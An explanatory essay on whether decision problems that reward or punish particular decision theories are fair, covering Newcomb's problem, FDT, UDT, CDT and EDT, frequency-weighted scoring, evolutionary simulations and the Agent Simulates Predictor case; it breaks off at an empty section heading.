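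One reply is that these examples aren't specific to FDT, since someone could persecute the followers of any theory. This shows that the examples can't refute FDT as a theory of rational choice. But the critic was attacking the claim that FDT always gets its followers the most utility, and one counterexample refutes that. Defenders of FDT must therefore limit their claim to fair problems. MacAskill says that this is a weak argument if they can't define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting. The formal classes that cousin_it describes help define fair problems, but they don't show that someone choosing a theory for his daughter should care only about those problems.

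It also matters what the persecutors respond to. The law in the 2026 example punishes people for what they think about FDT, so a woman might escape punishment by changing her mind, or by following FDT without having any opinion about it. If she knows about the law early enough and can adopt a different theory, FDT itself would recommend doing so. A comment on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which giving up LDT doesn't help, because the game pays $0 to anyone who has ever implemented it and $100 to everyone else.

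Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, proposed making "gets the most utility" more precise by judging UDT by the expected utility of its policies under the prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before observing anything. He also argued that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents predictably end up in it, and that we should then judge agents by how well they handle that whole process.

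MacAskill objected that a prior can be out of date. If someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and prefers hummus, it would be silly for her to choose avocado because of her prior. Demski answered that the best policy under her prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. This is convincing for sandwiches, but it doesn't help with persecution. Demski claims that UDT is optimal for single-player games that can be drawn as trees, where payoffs can't depend directly on an agent's algorithm. If people burn her for using UDT, her payoff does depend directly on her algorithm, so the claim doesn't cover her case.

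The argument for counting unfair problems succeeds when the purpose is to choose a theory for use in the world. But the existence of persecutors doesn't determine how much weight they should get. One person in a remote village who burns followers of FDT shouldn't count as much as a million ordinary bargains.

### Weighting problems by how often they occur

Wei Dai proposes looking for the best trade-off across the problems that people or their AI systems will face. To score a theory, we multiply its average payoff on each kind of problem by how often that kind occurs, then add up the results. Wolpert's formula for search has the same structure. It multiplies an algorithm's performance on each problem by the probability of meeting that problem, then adds up the results.

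Suppose there are two theories, A and B, with these average payoffs:

| Kind of problem | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like | 100 | 10 |
| Hostile to A | 0 | 50 |
| All others | Same as B | Same as A |

Each Newcomb-like problem puts A's followers 90 ahead, and each hostile one puts them 50 behind. If *n* is the number of Newcomb-like problems they face and *h* is the number of hostile ones, their total lead is:

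90*n* − 50*h*

This is positive when *h* is less than 1.8 times *n*. With 100 Newcomb-like problems and 150 hostile ones, A's followers earn 10,000 from these two kinds of problem and B's earn 8,500. With 200 hostile problems, A's followers still earn 10,000, but B's earn 11,000.

Excluding hostile problems amounts to setting *h* to zero, so A wins however many persecutors there are. Counting each problem in a published list once is no better. With one problem of each kind, A wins by 100 to 60. If someone then invents a second story about people who hate A, B wins by 110 to 100, even though nothing in the world has changed.

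The payoffs must include everything that follows from an encounter. A person who dies at the stake also loses whatever she would have gained from later problems, so a payoff of 0 would understate her loss.

Nobody knows the frequencies, but we may not need precise figures to decide. In the example, we need to know only whether hostile problems are more or less than 1.8 times as common as Newcomb-like ones. If all reasonable estimates of that ratio are below 0.5, A is the better choice. If they range from 1 to 3, the calculation won't settle the matter without a better estimate.

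Past frequencies are a guide only if the future resembles the past. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Jones's, but unless we make some assumption about what the world is like, we have no more reason to expect this to continue than to expect the reverse. Most of us are happy to make such an assumption, but it is less safe when other people are watching which theory does well and can profit from changing their behavior.

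Another objection is that the frequencies change as theories become more popular. Suppose hostile problems are three times as common as Newcomb-like ones when everyone follows A, and that this ratio falls in proportion to A's share of the population. It reaches 1.8 when 60% of people follow A. Below that share, A's followers do better, and above it, B's do. If people tend to copy whoever is doing well, the population will settle at around 60%, where neither theory has an advantage. A single set of frequencies can't represent this, so we need to ask how a theory performs at different levels of popularity.

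Weighting also makes the best theory depend on where it is used. Theory A may be best in one city and theory B in another, which seems odd if we expected a theory of rationality to hold everywhere. MacAskill accepts that the best procedure to follow depends on the world. He adds that it won't look much like any of the standard theories, since nobody's brain could handle their calculations at every moment. Greene also treats a theory's success as contingent, and holds that the rational act is the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the situation at hand. Local answers make sense if we want to know which theory to use, but a change in the local persecutors seems irrelevant to what a rational choice *is*, which the weighted score doesn't measure.

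### Simulated populations of FDT and CDT followers

Computer simulations can show what happens when a theory's success affects how common it becomes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations of FDT and CDT agents over many generations. In each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, choosing high earners more often, and removes 1%, choosing low earners more often. It also assigns 0.1% of agents a new type at random.

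One simulation used a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 started with equal numbers of FDT followers, agents who always cooperated and agents who always defected. The defectors represented CDT, because CDT followers always defect when the game is played once. Before choosing, each agent received a signal that correctly identified the opponent's type 90% of the time.

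Under these conditions, FDT's followers cooperate when the signal identifies another FDT follower and defect otherwise. Their expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for CDT's followers and 3.1 for those who always cooperated. FDT came to dominate the population, even when CDT started with a large majority, though in that case it took longer and depended on the random changes of type. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT's followers always defected and did no better than CDT's. At around 65%, FDT eventually took over.

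In a second simulation, agents faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a 99% accurate predictor and prizes of 1,000 and 10,000. Agents following FDT could expect 9,910 per round and those following CDT 1,100, and FDT quickly took over. Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs. If the accuracy is too low or the larger prize is too small, FDT's followers also take both boxes, so the theories do equally well.

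In the third game, agents guessed a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. Some agents guessed at random. The population settled at about 78% FDT followers and 22% CDT followers. But Topper programmed the CDT followers to ignore one another's guesses, and acknowledges that this made their behavior rather shallow, so the result is weak evidence about CDT itself.

These simulations support FDT in populations where people can read each other moderately well. But they included nobody who punishes FDT's followers, so they don't directly show how much persecution FDT could survive. For a rough estimate, we can take the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and replace some games with meetings where FDT's followers get nothing and everyone else gets 4. In the first generation, FDT leads CDT by 0.7 per game, and the lead disappears if these meetings make up about 15% of all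 encounters. When nearly everyone follows FDT, its followers average about 6.7 per game and the remaining CDT followers 4.3, so the meetings would have to make up 37.5% of encounters to remove the lead.

The prisoner's dilemma simulation is also biased in FDT's favor. The signal reveals an opponent's type, and FDT's followers cooperate with opponents who appear to follow it too. They would usually defect against a new type of agent that always made the same choices as an FDT follower but sent a different signal. FDT therefore succeeds partly because its followers respond to one another's decision procedure.

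### Can a theory avoid losses by switching rules?

Wei Dai argued that we may not have to weigh one theory against another and choose between them. Suppose one theory does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor and badly on others, while a second does the reverse. We could build a procedure that works out which kind of problem it faces and applies the theory that does well there. This procedure is itself a decision theory, and it should do well on both kinds.

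Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that someone who follows EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion problem gets the better result in both. This works because nobody in either problem punishes switching theories.

A switching procedure doesn't have to recognize problems perfectly to beat A. Suppose Newcomb-like problems and problems hostile to A are equally common, and that the hostile opponents respond only to the rule an agent uses in that problem. Over one problem of each kind, A's followers earn 100 and B's earn 60. If a switching agent identifies each problem correctly with probability *c*, its expected total is 140*c* + 10, which is more than A's whenever *c* is above about 64%.

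An agent might also choose between rules by looking at their past results. This resembles cross-validation, a standard machine-learning technique that tests several methods on held-back data and picks the one that does best. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst. If all possible problems count equally, neither technique has an advantage. Nearly everyone trusts cross-validation anyway, but an opponent who can see an agent's records might choose problems on which its most successful rule fails.

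The argument for switching fails when someone punishes the switching procedure itself, which we can call M. Suppose a woman pays $100 to everyone who has always followed B and fines everyone who uses M to choose between A and B. An agent using M may correctly recognize her and apply B, but she will still fine it for using M. Adding another procedure to decide when to use M won't help in general, because she or someone else could punish that one too. M is a decision theory, so the impossibility proof applies to it too.

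M can't always escape by rewriting itself, either. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues against the idea that LDT's followers could never regret their theory because they could copy any theory that did better. In the game with the painted rock, the opponent gives way to a natural rock because the rock could never have done anything else. But if an agent turns itself into a $9 rock, the opponent knows that the agent had a choice and refuses to give way. The opponent also refuses if someone builds a robot that always asks for $9.

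Because people could persecute switchers, switching can't produce a theory that is best everywhere. Wei Dai may still be right about Agent Simulates Predictor, the problem his argument addressed. We still have to compare M with A and B by how often each kind of problem occurs. Suppose that M recognizes problems perfectly and earns 100 on Newcomb-like problems and 50 on those hostile to A. A third kind of problem, hostile to M, gives M's followers 0 and everyone else 60. M then beats A if problems hostile to M are less than five-sixths as common as problems hostile to A, and it beats B if they are less than 1.5 times as common as Newcomb-like problems.

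## The complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality

The oldest charge of unfairness in decision theory is against Newcomb's problem. When one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", two-boxers answer that the predictor has set money aside for people who choose irrationally. If they are right, two-boxers' smaller winnings are no more evidence against CDT than the alphabetizer's reward is evidence for choosing alphabetically.

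### Riches reserved for the irrational

This answer goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976), an early defense of CDT. They concluded that if someone predicts behavior well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do better than rational ones.

The philosopher David Lewis quoted this moral with approval. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Box B was already empty when they chose, and the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call irrationality "pre-rewarded" because the money is in place before anyone chooses, and he didn't want to suggest that the choice puts it there.

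Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept the moral too. Whatever rationality turns out to be, it seems that a good enough predictor could make people rich for violating it. To test this, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. There are three possibilities:

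- **One-boxing is irrational according to EDT.** The predictor leaves the million for people he expects to one-box. One-boxing is then excellent news, so EDT recommends it.
- **Two-boxing is irrational according to EDT.** He leaves the million for people he expects to two-box, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- **Neither is irrational.** He never leaves the million. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more, so one-boxing is irrational after all.

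Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out the policy he announced. For a follower of EDT, expecting a choice to come with a million makes that choice rational. She can miss out on such a reward only if she doesn't expect it.

Some people suggested to Lewis that an agent in this story could decide to two-box by reasoning that she is going to do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for her, so she had better take the $1,000. Lewis objected that if she is already certain what she will do, she has no decision left to make.

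Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. *Richness and rationality* (*Synthese*, 2018) also concludes that the argument from riches ends in deadlock. The complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality can therefore persuade only people who already think one-boxing is irrational.

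The proof covers only rewards for acts. It doesn't rule out a demon who pays everyone except followers of EDT, whatever they choose.

### Rachel and Irene

Unlike that demon, Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone she expects to take only box B, regardless of the algorithm behind the choice. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* rejects the charge that she rewards the irrational for this reason. Even a follower of CDT who one-boxed by mistake would get the million if the predictor had foreseen the mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, the problem is decision-determined but not action-determined.

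This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the predictor punishes CDT as such, but Lewis didn't claim that she checks which theory people follow. He thought that one-boxing is irrational however someone arrives at it, and that she rewards people because they are about to one-box, which she can do while treating all theories alike.

The philosopher James Joyce explains the two-boxer's position with a story in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), which Greene quotes. On Friday, a rich psychologist predicts whether you will accept $1,000 if he offers it to you. He deposits $1,000,000 in your account if he expects you to refuse, and nothing if he expects you to accept. On Monday, he stops you on your way to the bank and makes the offer. Rachel accepts and Irene refuses. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she isn't the type of person the psychologist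 expects to refuse, so the million was never in her account and $1,000 was the most she could get.

Rachel can admit that she envies Irene for her options, though not for her choice. If Rachel had already had a million in the bank, she would still have taken the $1,000.

A defender of FDT will find this envy hard to understand. Irene had better options only because of what she was going to choose. If Rachel had shared Irene's genes and upbringing but had still been going to accept the $1,000, the psychologist would have deposited nothing. Rachel might answer that she wishes she had been a refuser on Friday, when it could have helped her, but that this gives her no reason to refuse on Monday.

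### Did the two-boxer have a chance?

Rachel's answer suggests comparing people's winnings only if they had the same opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends this idea with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in box B if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month, a blue-eyed man called Blue takes one box and a green-eyed man called Green takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 and Green usually makes $1,000. Nobody would conclude that Blue is choosing well, since he gives up $1,000 a month and is rich because of his eyes.

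According to Wells, the taunt in Newcomb's problem relies on this argument:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice there and CDT doesn't.

Wells accepts that EDT's followers are richer but explains this differently. Suppose the predictor scans people's brains and predicts one-boxing only when she finds a certain neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E, and two-boxers tend to lack it. EDT's followers are then rich because people with E usually find a full box, just as people with blue eyes do in Bluecomb.

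In Bluecomb, Green knows his eye color, so his choice gives him no evidence about box B, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent doesn't know whether she has E, and E is useful to the predictor only because it correlates with one-boxing. A one-boxer can say that having E is part of being someone who one-boxes, rather than a separate piece of luck. Bluecomb shows that riches can mislead us about rationality, but not that they mislead us in Newcomb's problem.

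In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) attacks the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He borrows a story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in the debate about free will. In the original, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if necessary. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Many people think Jones couldn't have done otherwise, even though nobody interfered with him.

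In one of Ahmed's versions, Jones votes by pressing one of two buttons, M or O. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that must occur before he can choose M. If the pattern occurred, Black would reprogram the voting machine to record a vote for O whichever button Jones pressed. Jones seems to have no opportunity to record a vote for M, although he could press M.

Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M is one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing. Jones presses O, the pattern never occurs, and he gets $1,000. The argument is:

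1. Jones had an opportunity to press M, because Black did nothing to stop him.
2. Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000, because Black was ready to prevent that.
3. So Jones had an opportunity to get $1,000,000.

A two-boxer can deny the second premise on the grounds that Black hadn't reprogrammed the machine, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M. But by the same reasoning, Jones could have recorded a vote for M in the voting case, because Black hadn't touched that machine either. Ahmed therefore concludes only that anyone who thinks Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the voting case can't defend two-boxers by saying that they never had a chance at the million. Someone who doesn't share that intuition can keep the defence.

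Ahmed also considers the objection that Jones couldn't have pressed M, since the necessary pattern was missing. This objection would be awkward for a two-boxer, because if Jones could only press O, he had no decision to make, and we can't credit CDT with good advice.

### A coin toss designed to give everyone the same chance

Wells also tries to turn the taunt against EDT, using a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, but can choose to pay either $3,000 or nothing for it. Paying looks absurd, since it doesn't change what is inside.

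The complication is a light. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets the light as follows:

| | Box contains the check | Box contains the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects the agent to pay | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |
| Predictor expects the agent to take it for free | On | On or off, by a coin toss |

The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. To keep the sums simple, suppose the predictor is never wrong.

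If the light is on, paying for the box would be evidence that the predictor expected payment, and in that case the box must contain the check. Paying would therefore guarantee a gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of an invoice, for an average gain of about $2,667, so a follower of EDT pays. If the light is off, she also pays, because paying means an average loss of about $3,667, while taking the box for free guarantees a loss of $4,000.

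She can foresee that if she looks, she will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the fee instead, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays the fee. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free in either case, and gains $1,000 on average. Both get the check half the time, so Wells thinks only their decisions can explain the difference.

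One objection is that the EDT follower would do just as well if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT follower can't bind herself either, and a limitation they share can't explain why one of them does worse.

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT with three claims:

1. Wells hasn't presented a decision problem in which EDT's followers have the same opportunities as CDT's and end up poorer.
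2. His example could stand for any of four decision problems, and EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all of them, though they typically have better opportunities.
3. In a different case, CDT's followers have the same opportunities for making money as EDT's and end up worse off.

The last claim matters most for the equal-opportunity standard. If it is correct, two-boxers can't use that standard to favor CDT, even if they are right to apply it to Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) gives his own case where a series of choices leaves EDT's followers predictably worse off than CDT's. But he doesn't treat such results as decisive, because for almost any two theories, one can find cases that favor either one.

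### The same boxes and different averages

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the disagreement as a conversation between two contestants on a game show. The open box contains $10,000, the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Erica takes one box and Chloe takes both. If each of them played many times, their average winnings would be:

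- Erica: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Chloe: 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $1,010,000 = $110,000

Chloe objects that Erica had more money in front of her. She wants to know how each of them would have done with the other's boxes:

| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| With Erica's boxes (the million is there 90% of the time) | $900,000 | $910,000 |
| With Chloe's boxes (the million is there 10% of the time) | $100,000 | $110,000 |

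Erica and Chloe accept the same numbers in the table but compare different ones. Erica compares $900,000 with $110,000. Chloe compares the figures within each row, where taking both boxes always yields $10,000 more.

If the predictor is 90% reliable about everyone, nobody should be expected to average two of these amounts. To average $910,000, for example, someone would have to take both boxes every time while the predictor expected her to take one in nine games out of ten. The predictor would then be wrong about her in nine games out of ten. Chloe can reply that she is pointing out that Erica left $10,000 behind in every game, not forecasting anyone's winnings.

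Chloe's method has a problem in another of Gallow's games. A contestant chooses between a black door and a white door, and the predictor, who is 80% reliable here, has put $100 behind the door she expects the contestant *not* to open. People who open the black door average $20, but with the money where it was, they would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The reverse is true for people who open the white door. If a choice is irrational whenever the alternative would have done better in the same circumstances, opening either door is irrational.

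After several attempts to repair the method, Chloe decides to ask how much money each choice squanders compared with the alternative in the same circumstances. Each door squanders $60, so she may open either. One-boxing squanders $10,000 and two-boxing squanders nothing, so she should take both boxes. On this view, a rational person is someone whose choices create wealth, though she may still end up poorer than someone who was given more by the predictor.

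Erica illustrates a drawback of this with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is 90% reliable.

| | Average winnings | Average from the other envelope in the same circumstances | Money squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

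Chloe's rule tells her to take X, although people who take Y make twice as much. Unlike Rachel, she can't say that she got as much as she could have, because she could have had $20 on average with the same envelopes. Her only defence is that people who take Y waste more. Chloe accepts this result, but it makes wealth creation look less attractive as a test of rationality than it did in Newcomb's problem.

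### Comparisons that one-boxers also reject

Chloe isn't the only one who calls some comparisons unfair. In the final version of Gallow's conversation, the contestants also play a round in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor expected Fred to take one box, so Fred sees $1,000,000 in it and takes only that box. Erica and Chloe each see that the same box is empty. Erica, who follows EDT, thinks Fred made a mistake by leaving $1,000 behind, although he is far richer than she is.

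When Chloe asks why Fred's riches don't show that he is rational, Erica says she and Fred faced different choices. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see that his box was full, and Erica could see that hers was empty. In the round with a closed box, neither Erica nor Chloe knew what was inside, so Erica thinks it is fair to compare them.

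Erica's position follows from EDT. Once she can see inside the boxes, her choice gives her no new evidence about their contents, so taking both gets her $1,000 more. But the predictor can foresee this. Greene notes that followers of both CDT and EDT tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent, so followers of some other theory can ask both groups why they aren't rich. Erica has to answer much as Rachel did, by pointing out that the other person had a million in front of him.

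Wells describes a version in which the open box contains $1,000 and looking inside the closed box is optional. With a 90% reliable predictor, a follower of EDT expects $900,000 if she chooses without looking and $101,000 if she looks, because she knows she would then take both boxes. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. Someone who looks and still takes only the closed box averages $900,000 without paying anything. FDT recommends this behavior, which Wells calls insane.

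So defenders of each theory have a different idea of what two agents must have in common before we can compare their winnings:

| | What the agents must have in common | Is the comparison fair with a closed box? | Is it fair with transparent boxes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxer who follows CDT | What is in the boxes | No | No |
| One-boxer who follows EDT | Options, evidence, probabilities and desires | Yes | No |
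| One-boxer who follows FDT | The rules of the problem, including how the predictor responds | Yes | Yes |

In these two problems, each theory's defenders propose a standard that lets their theory avoid an embarrassing comparison. This is a reason for suspicion, and Schwarz accuses FDT's defenders of tailoring their standard this way. But it doesn't prove bad faith, because each standard also follows from the theory's account of what a choice is.

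### Rating acts or rating agents

The dispute has lasted because the two sides are rating different things. Chloe rates an act, treating the contents of the boxes as already settled. Defenders of FDT rate an agent or a policy, and count the situations the agent brings on herself by being predictable. Greene compares this to choosing which variable to change in an experiment. Two-boxing does better if we change only the act, and one-boxing does better if we change the theory the agent follows.

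MacAskill makes room for both answers by distinguishing a criterion of right choice, which determines which choices are right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to make them. Someone may believe that the right act is always the one with the best consequences and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people who calculate tend to make excuses. Similarly, CDT could be the correct criterion even if its followers have good reason to give a robot a one-boxing procedure, as long as they do so before the predictor examines it.

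On this view, the winnings of people who follow a procedure are evidence about that procedure, so they matter to someone choosing a program. But someone asking which act is right once the boxes are filled can ignore the two-boxers' losses without calling the problem unfair.

Not everyone accepts that a good procedure can lead to wrong choices. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Greene quotes, held that a disposition to choose is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that the rationality of acts depends on that of dispositions. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, presents Derek Parfit's case against him. It begins with a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. Irrationality would clearly be useful there, but it would be strange to say that this made foolish choices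 rational.

The example shows that irrationality can be useful. It doesn't show that one-boxing is a case of useful irrationality, because the demon responds to how well people think, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. Gauthier's supporters hold that this difference matters to the rationality of an act, two-boxers disagree, and both need an argument for their view.

Rating acts and rating policies can lead to opposite verdicts, as in a case of MacAskill's. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs her $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if the predictor expected the agent to take the right-hand box, and the predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left-hand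 box. This policy saves $100 almost every time and is better unless the agent values her life at more than about 100 trillion trillion dollars, but an agent who follows it after seeing the bomb kills herself to save $100. Anyone who rates acts will regard the case as a refutation of FDT, while someone who rates policies can reply that people who would take the left-hand box almost never see a bomb.

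A proposal from July 2026 would settle the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. Followers of CDT already agree that binding oneself in advance can be worthwhile, as in the case of the researcher with the computer virus. The proposal extends this to one general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps it will act as FDT recommends, even when faced with the bomb. She can say that she had good reason to make her future self act irrationally, without claiming that each act is rational.

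This lets two-boxers follow FDT's advice without giving up their view of what is rational in the moment. But it can't help Gallow's contestants, who learn about the prediction only after filming begins, when the boxes are already full or empty.

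## Agent Simulates Predictor, a disputed case

Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) get $1 million in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers complain of unfairness, but only $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP).

The boxes and payoffs are the same as before, but the predictor can't run the agent's program from start to finish. She bases her prediction on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent has enough computing power to simulate her completely.

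### How the stronger agent loses

If the agent follows UDT, the problem goes like this:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what she put in box B.
2. It compares its options. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't follow the agent's simulation in detail, but she knows that the agent will run it and then take both boxes whatever it finds. She therefore leaves box B empty.
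4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000.

A much simpler program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily tell what it will do. Neither the predictor nor the UDT agent has made a factual mistake.

This result is surprising because UDT agents one-box, leaving the $1,000 behind, when box B is transparent. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) listed ASP as an open problem, and a commenter asked why an agent that can "see through" both boxes by simulating the predictor wouldn't one-box for the same reason.

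The difference is that UDT ignores observations but not calculations, as in the demand game. Seeing a million dollars through glass is an observation, but the output of the predictor's program is a mathematical fact, and UDT's followers use every such fact they can work out when they compare policies. Wei Dai says that UDT1.1, the version that compares whole policies, is not updateless about logical facts. Once the agent has calculated that box B is empty, it gives this a probability of 1 whether it supposes that it will take one box or two, so its choice seems to have no effect on the contents.

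The commenter suggested that the agent could choose not to simulate the predictor. cousin_it replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles this case automatically, whereas existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". To one-box, the agent would need a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. It can't find this proof because it doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing power on the search.

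### An origin in bargaining

Gary Drescher, who worked on decision theory on LessWrong and a private mailing list, came up with ASP. He did so by April 2010, when Wei Dai credited him with the trick of converting multi-agent problems into versions of Newcomb's problem and used the trick to make two more such versions.

Wei Dai believes Drescher was distilling a bargaining problem like the demand game, in which a human can safely ask for $9 because his opponent will foresee the demand and give way. The predictor in ASP is in a similar position. She knows the agent will work out her move and give the best reply, so she can settle her move first.

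Unlike the human in the demand game, the predictor in ASP gains nothing from the agent's loss. She only wants to forecast correctly, so the outcome can't be blamed on greed, as it might be in the demand game. The agent loses the million only because it treats her forecast as settled.

### When predicting the predictor does no harm

An agent can sometimes predict its predictor and still get the million dollars. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the LessWrong user orthonormal, compares two setups in which the agent and the predictor each search for mathematical proofs about the other.

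One of them uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, and can search proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, a stronger system of axioms for set theory, but can search only proofs up to a certain length. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove the same about ZFC.

The predictor fills box B only if she finds a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

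| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited length | PA, any length | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, limited length | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can prove that it one-boxes exactly when the predictor can prove that it does. It therefore finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and no proof of anything better, so it takes one box.

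The second row is a formal model of ASP, which the post credits to Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it). The predictor's search has a limit, so the agent can work through all of it and prove what is in the box. But the agent can't prove in PA that the predictor's axioms are reliable, so it can't prove that her forecast will match its choice. It proves only that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whatever is in the box. The predictor can prove that the agent will reason this way, so she leaves the box empty.

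Soares and Fallenstein warned that proof-based UDT can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome, and that such proofs may be unavailable when other parties are searching for proofs about the agent.

A commenter on orthonormal's post points out that one could defend two-boxing in the second case, since the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This defense is reasonable for an agent that trusts only what it can prove, but a person in its place could trust the predictor because of the predictor's record. The commenter also finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay $0 without also proving that it would pay $1,000,000.

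### The charge of unfairness

Chris_Leong doubted that ASP was fair because the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. Suppose two agents both take one box, but one decides quickly and the other calculates for too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor may fill the box for the first agent and leave it empty for the second. Their payoffs would then differ even though they made the same choice, so the problem isn't decision-determined.

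In one of Wei Dai's variants from 2010, the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box within that time. The real agent can run for 10^200 steps. If it takes one box after 10^150 steps, it gets nothing.

In his other variant, the agent chooses one of a million boxes. The predictor has used 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts she could find, to forecast the choice. She has put $1,000,000 in every box except the one she expects the agent to take. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps to choose and can't see her program. In this variant, the agent does well by being hard to predict.

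Wei Dai, the inventor of UDT, concluded that many properties of the computation behind a decision can affect the outcome, besides the decision itself. Chris_Leong made essentially the same point years later. Wei Dai took it as a reason to improve the theory.

The charge of unfairness holds for the variant with the time limit, and for any version of ASP in which the predictor fails to recognize some one-boxers. But it doesn't explain why agents that follow UDT lose. In the original problem, the agent takes both boxes and the predictor correctly expects it to, so she hasn't mistaken a complicated one-boxer for a two-boxer. If the agent were certain to take one box whatever its simulation showed, the predictor might well be able to tell, since she could know its choice without following the simulation.

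Vladimir Nesov objected to the problem for another reason. He said the predictor is effectively a rock, because her forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the problem merely stipulates that the rock has "two-box" written on it. On this view, a UDT agent with an empty box and a simple one-boxer with a full one face different problems, so the one-boxer's winnings aren't evidence against UDT. Joyce's Rachel made a similar complaint about Irene's million.

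Drescher replied that the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but that UDT's own verdict isn't enough reason to think that sense is the right one. Thirteen years after the original exchange, Wei Dai also rejected the comparison with a rock. The predictor reasons about which theory the agent uses and what the agent will do with its computing power. The same reasoning would lead her to fill the box for a simple one-boxer, whereas a rock would be the same for everyone.

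Nesov has since said he prefers a version in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and what to do with the result. This is a better test of a decision theory because it makes the agent's use of its knowledge one of its decisions.

### Repeating the problem

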